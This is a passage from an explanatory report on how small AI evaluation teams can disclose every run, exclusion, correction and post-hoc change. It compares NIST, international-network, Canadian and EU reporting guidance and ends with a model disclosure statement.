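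Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, come closer to listing every run. They asked whether language models can work out what a small medical prediction network has learned. In their appendix, they report that they launched up to 14 runs at once, more than planned, and overloaded the service. They stopped seven batches that had been running for two to ten minutes, then queued them again. They also repeated three runs that had failed with capacity errors, using identical prompts. Two later runs lost their connection five times before producing a reply, and Liu and Yang kept those records too.

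All this looks harmless, because most runs in the study took more than ten minutes to return their single reply. A note on whether any stopped batch had already returned an answer would resolve the question.

Liu and Yang also list when they saved each of 13 plans and when the first run under it began. In five cases, the run began in the same minute that the plan was saved. The plans came first, but nobody else had time to object, and the times come from a private repository. Liu and Yang disclose that they designed later experiments after seeing earlier results.

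Yang and Wang similarly wrote each stage's rules after seeing the stages before it, and they say of their design, "this is not preregistration". Saying so makes their work somewhat less prestigious but gives readers an accurate idea of how they did it. They also list an analysis script whose hash they recorded only after the first call.

Yang and Wang also kept unanswered calls in the denominator. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beam designs, accepted 2 and gave no answer to 15, mostly because it ran out of time. They report a rejection rate of 3 of 20, or 15%. Without the unanswered calls, it would have been 3 of 5, or 60%.

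### Corrections after publication

An audit history continues after the report is published. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon estimates. Its curve-fitting program had penalized steep success-rate curves, making all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were overestimated. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the old figures had been up to 25% too high (1/0.8 = 1.25).

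METR's public update log has a one-line entry for the correction: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Readers can't tell from it whether the figures rose or fell. A longer post from METR gives the old and new formulas and compares every model's estimates before and after. Its author also looked for other weaknesses and fitted about ten alternative curves. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, so the mistake mattered less than the choice between defensible methods. The longer post is the best of the corrections described here because it shows both the error and how much it matters compared with the remaining uncertainty.

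Earlier versions of *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) sorted runs of two language models into "clean" and "spoiled" and calculated detection rates of 93% and 100% from them. A later version withdraws the sorting and both rates. Its appendix lists nine corrections, but the main text doesn't mark where they were made. Because the author had kept the logs of all 26 runs, they could recheck them and found, for example, that eight runs had given seven identical ratings. If the author had deleted the "spoiled" runs, nobody could have discovered that the label was unsound.

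A correction to a small evaluation can be short if it gives the old figure, the new one, the cause and the effect on the conclusion. A team might write: "Correction, 2 July: the answer key for item 14 was wrong. The score is 27 of 40, not 28, and still meets the threshold of 26. We checked the other 39 keys and found no more errors."

### Can a long log hide a poor measurement?

A sceptic could object that hashes, signatures and numbered deviations make a study look rigorous without improving what it measures. Salomon and colleagues' study supports this. Its safeguards included a check that the tasks were hard enough, but the two models passed about 92% and 97% of the tests without being given a fictional identity. The researchers didn't want to make the tasks artificially tricky, so they signed an amendment that downgraded correctness to a secondary measure and continued. As they acknowledge,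 the study could not have detected an improvement in correctness.

A later audit also found that one of the 12 task prompts had leaked notes about the hidden tests. The main claim was that an identity's effect on output length differs between the models. In a follow-up analysis that allowed for differences between tasks, that difference only just met the study's threshold (p = 0.0074, against a limit of 0.0083), and it no longer did when the leaked task was excluded (p = 0.0185). A signature or hash would not have prevented either problem.

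Readers know about the easy tasks, the leaked prompt and the fragile result only because Salomon and colleagues published them. The objection is right that a log can't make a measurement valid, but without these records the study would have looked stronger while having the same weaknesses.

A reader can test a ledger in several ways:

- Run numbers should have no gaps, and each row should have a matching file of raw answers.
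- The reader can recalculate the published score from those answers.
- If the team excluded three full runs for reasons unrelated to their scores, the reported run should be the best of the four only a quarter of the time. One such case proves little, but a team whose reported run is always the best has some explaining to do.
- The provider's usage record should roughly match the ledger. The four runs above involved 107 attempts (10 + 17 + 40 + 40), plus debugging. A record of 600 would suggest that some runs are missing.

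None of these checks will catch a team that used a second account without disclosing it. They also can't show whether the items test what the team says they test. Someone has to read the items and answers to judge that, and with only 40 of each, a reader who knows the field can do it in an afternoon.

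## What do current reporting standards ask for, and what would a complete report contain?

A team that publishes a run ledger and the score of every full run discloses more than the main government documents on AI evaluation specifically ask for. The firmest guidance in those documents is on confidence intervals, which a reader can calculate anyway from a score such as "28 of 40". They contain much less about excluded items, changed rules and earlier runs, which a reader can't work out from the score.

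### Four official documents

In January 2026, NIST released a draft called AI 800-2, which covers automated tests of language models. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of the draft, the agency describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version had appeared by early December. NIST has meanwhile issued other drafts, including templates for public documentation by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, and, in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI, and "uplift" is the help that AI gives people with a task.)

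Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the nine practices in NIST's draft. Under these practices, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, document their settings, track results and qualify their claims. They should also consider publishing results for each item as well as averages, and the draft lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. None of the nine practices is specifically about pilots, exclusions or abandoned runs.

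The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times when they tested 14 models, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They argue that an average doesn't show whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. Planned repeats would also make selective reporting harder, because a team that has promised the average of five runs can't publish the best one instead. But readers still wouldn't learn about any runs the team made before those five.

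The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice in *Best Practice*. The document dates from July 2026 and is the Network's first of this kind, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* advises evaluators who adjust a prompt, a setting or a scoring guide to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also advises them to list the settings they tried and discarded, and to label each log as belonging to a debugging, development or final run.

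This comes close to a run ledger. The Network says that such records let others judge whether the final test was fair, which implies that the records should be shared. However, its document has no section on what a report should contain. The Network describes preregistration as best practice in its glossary.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. It doesn't mention pilots, exclusions or earlier runs.

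The fourth document is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to show compliance. An independent team testing someone else's model on 40 items has no such obligation.

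| | NIST AI 800-2 | The Network | ISED | EU code, Appendix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary draft | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary to sign, under a binding law |
| Uncertainty | Quantify it | Report it | Intervals in almost all evaluations | General criteria only |
| Pilot threshold | No separate practice | Small trial runs, but no threshold | Not mentioned | General criteria only |
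| Exclusions | No separate practice; item-level results would reveal some | Record faults and repairs; no rule for the denominator | Not mentioned | General criteria only |
| Post-hoc changes | Document the settings | Record each change, its reason and its effect | Not mentioned | General criteria only |
| Earlier runs | Track results | Record discarded settings; label each run | Not mentioned | General criteria only |

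A team could satisfy a general criterion such as reproducibility while publishing only the best of five runs, since another run on the same items would usually score within several points of the published result. Evaluators have to look to the CONSORT extension for pilot trials or to Vaccaro's preregistration template for explicit requests about pilots and earlier attempts.

### Advice that suits larger evaluations

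The team in the running example falls outside the Network's stated scope because it wrote its own items. Some of the Network's advice would also harm a small evaluation if the team followed it exactly.

The Network suggests splitting the items three ways so that evaluators don't tune a prompt on the items they later report: two to five for manual exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 50 items, the team would have only 10 to 15 left to score, too few for a useful interval. In a footnote, the Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its share. With so few items, the team was right to keep the sets separate but reverse the proportions, using 10 items for the pilot and 40 for the score.

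The Network also recommends doing small early runs to confirm that results are "broadly in the expected range", and comparing results with the developer's published scores. Both steps are good at exposing a broken setup, but if a team looks for faults only when its score differs from the developer's, its results will drift towards the developer's. The team can avoid this by listing its checks for faults beforehand and doing all of them whatever the score.

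The Network also advises reading transcripts, especially those from failed or anomalous runs. A team with 40 items should read the transcripts for all 40.

ISED's guidance gives an example in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED doesn't name its method, but the figures match the Wilson interval. It then warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. That conclusion is correct, since even if the second model got everything the first got right, plus four more, an exact test would give p = 0.125. But overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether two models differ when both answer the same questions. To run the exact test, a reader needs the number of questions on which only one model was right, and ISED's minimum disclosures don't include it.

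### How much evaluators publish

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest look at current practice. It combines public records of evaluation runs, benchmark descriptions and model information into one database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its software checks whether each record contains the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum answer length. For AI agents, they also include the harness and the limits on the run.

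| What the records contain | Share |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Basic settings filled in, developers' own results | 0.0% |
| Basic settings filled in, third parties' results for the same models and benchmarks | 16.6% |
| Model-benchmark pairs reported by one party only | 98.2% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Benchmarks with a link to a preregistration | 0.0% |

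The comparison between developers and third parties rests on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, a small and unusual part of the nearly 50,000 pairs in the database. Many of the records come from software that converts logs or copies leaderboards, so the database might not contain a temperature that a developer gave only in the text of a long report. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record, not to their platform. The figures show that a reader comparing many models will rarely find the settings in a usable form, but they are weaker evidence that developers never disclosed them.

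The empty preregistration field is weak evidence of poor practice, because Evaluation Cards appears to have introduced the field itself, and few evaluators would have had a reason to fill it in.

The 98.2% is more troubling, because it means almost no published score has a second score from someone else. Independent reporting is least common where small, expensive test sets are typical. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

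When more than one party reported a score, the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results are counted. Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same measure. Reuel and colleagues give both figures but include only the larger one in their list of headline findings.

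The threshold also doesn't account for chance, as they acknowledge. In the earlier example of a model with an expected score of 28, two honestly reported runs on the same 40 items would differ by more than five percentage points about 38% of the time. When a small evaluation is flagged this way, readers should look at the item-level results before they suspect either party.

*Evaluation Cards*, a careful paper on reporting, gives 101,843 results in its abstract and 101,955 in its main text. The difference of 112 is far too small to affect any of the conclusions, but with a dated note, readers would know whether the database grew or someone removed results.

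Reuel and colleagues designed their evaluation cards after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and extracting 730 recommendations. The resulting framework covers pilots, commitments made before a run and changes made during it. The cards leave these out, so even a complete card would not show that a score was the best of five runs. Reuel and colleagues omitted them because such decisions seldom appear in published reports and because evaluators resist forms they have to fill in by hand. Preregistration systems are supposed to record these decisions instead.

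The worry about effort is reasonable, since earlier documentation forms have had little uptake. But the solution is partly circular, because the form leaves out the number of runs on the grounds that evaluators seldom publish it, and without a field for it readers don't notice that it's missing. An empty temperature field at least shows readers that the temperature wasn't reported. A field for the number of full runs on the reported items would take seconds to fill in.

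### What evaluators have reason to withhold

Some test items are dangerous to publish. For example, questions about making a pathogen, published with their correct answers, could help someone make it. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators can replace hazardous items with a description of how they wrote and checked the set, and perhaps add harmless invented examples.

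Developers can disclose a lot about a chemical or biological test without revealing its hazardous questions. Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting these tests in model reports, developers should include details such as the number of items, the scoring method and the uncertainty of the result.

A team that keeps its items secret can still publish the ledger as a table with one row per item, giving an arbitrary ID number, the result in each run, and a code for any refusal, timeout or exclusion. Readers can then recalculate the score and its interval, see which items had different results between runs, and test the difference between two models. Broad topic labels, or none, are safer, because detailed ones can reveal to a malicious user which steps of a dangerous process the model can help with.

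Published test items can also contaminate the training data of later models. ISED proposes that evaluators keep a large share of each test set private. A model that does much better on the public items than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones. How large the private share should be is still under debate.

With 40 items, this check has very little power. Suppose the team publishes 20 items, and a later model gets 18 of those right but only 14 of the 20 private ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time (p = 0.24 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups), so the 20-percentage-point difference is only weak evidence of contamination. A small team that wants to reuse its items should keep all 40 private. It can publish the ten pilot items as examples instead, since they don't count towards the score.

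A team that registers a hash of its private items should add a long random string to the file of items, hash the whole file, and keep the string private too. If the team hashed each answer separately, anyone could uncover short answers such as "yes" or "12" by hashing guesses and looking for a match.

Confidentiality agreements are harder to work around. Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer may want a say in what they publish. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Evaluators should also state whether the developer reviewed the report before publication and what they left out at its request. If an agreement prevents a team from disclosing how many runs it made, the team should say so, and readers should treat the score as the best of an unknown number of runs.

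Governments also keep testing arrangements secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the US administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework after reaching an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. There may be good security reasons to withhold some test content, but rules on how evaluators count refusals, failed runs and exclusions rarely help an attacker, and outsiders can't interpret a pass without them.

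The remaining concern is the burden on small teams. The Network accepts that many outside evaluators are short of money and staff, and says that what they should do first is an open question. ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to the system's impact and risk, and warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming. For the team in the running example, the extra work is small, because the ledger has four rows and the harness already records most of their contents.

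If the team has time to add only one thing to its score, it should list every run it started on the reported items, with the number of items finished and the result. If only completed runs had to be listed, a team could hide a disappointing run by stopping it after 39 items and calling it aborted.

### A complete disclosure statement

The statement below is for the version of the running example in which a server failed and someone set the wrong token limit. It assumes the team registered its plan on 2 June.

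> We tested [model, version and access date] on 40 unpublished items, with one attempt at each. We registered our plan on 2 June, after trying four prompts on separate development items. The plan required at least 6 of 10 right answers in a pilot, and at least 26 of 40 in the main evaluation to support a true rate above 50%. The model got 7 of 10 in the pilot, which does not count towards the score, and 28 of 40 in the main evaluation (70%, with a 95% Wilson interval for similar items of 55% to 82%). We planned and scored 40 items and excluded none. We counted refusals and timeouts as failures. We started the main evaluation three times. On 3 June, a server failed after 17 items, and we discarded those attempts unscored because the harness could not resume. On 4 June, the model scored 24 of 40, but a limit of 1,000 tokens, instead of the planned 4,000, had cut off nine answers. We noticed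 this after seeing the score. On 5 June, we restored the planned limit, changed nothing else and reran all 40 items. All four additional right answers came from the nine items that had been cut off. The plan, the results for each item and a hash of the item file are public. We have no financial ties to the developer.

A sceptic may still regard the token limit as an excuse and treat the two full runs as two chances to reach 26. For a model with a true rate of 50%, that would raise the false-positive rate from 4% to about 7%, under the assumptions used earlier for five reruns. The sceptic can make this adjustment because the statement discloses both runs rather than only the second score.

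Much of the statement goes beyond official guidance. In the table, "none" means that none of the four documents lists a practice or minimum disclosure specifically about that part.

| Part of the statement | Who asks for it | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | NIST draft, the Network, ISED | Which system the result describes |
| Interval | NIST draft, the Network, ISED | Very little, if the report gives the count |
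| Ties to the developer | ISED | Whether the evaluator has an interest in the result |
| Results for each item | NIST draft, as an option to consider | Whether the score adds up |
| Registered plan | The Network, which calls preregistration best practice | Whether the threshold came before the score |
| Prompts tried; the fault and its repair | The Network, as records to keep | How much the team adjusted the test |
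| Pilot score and threshold | None | Whether the pilot could have stopped the evaluation |
| Items planned, scored and excluded | None | Whether the denominator shrank |
| Score of the superseded run | None, though the Network wants records of discarded settings and their effects | How many chances the model had |
| What the team had seen when it made each decision | None | Whether the score could have influenced the decision |
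| Hash of the item file | None | Whether the items stayed the same |

This team has no legal duty to follow the first six rows, because all three bodies' guidance is voluntary. The other five are based on the calculations and examples in the earlier sections, which show how much a score can change because of decisions the reader can't see.
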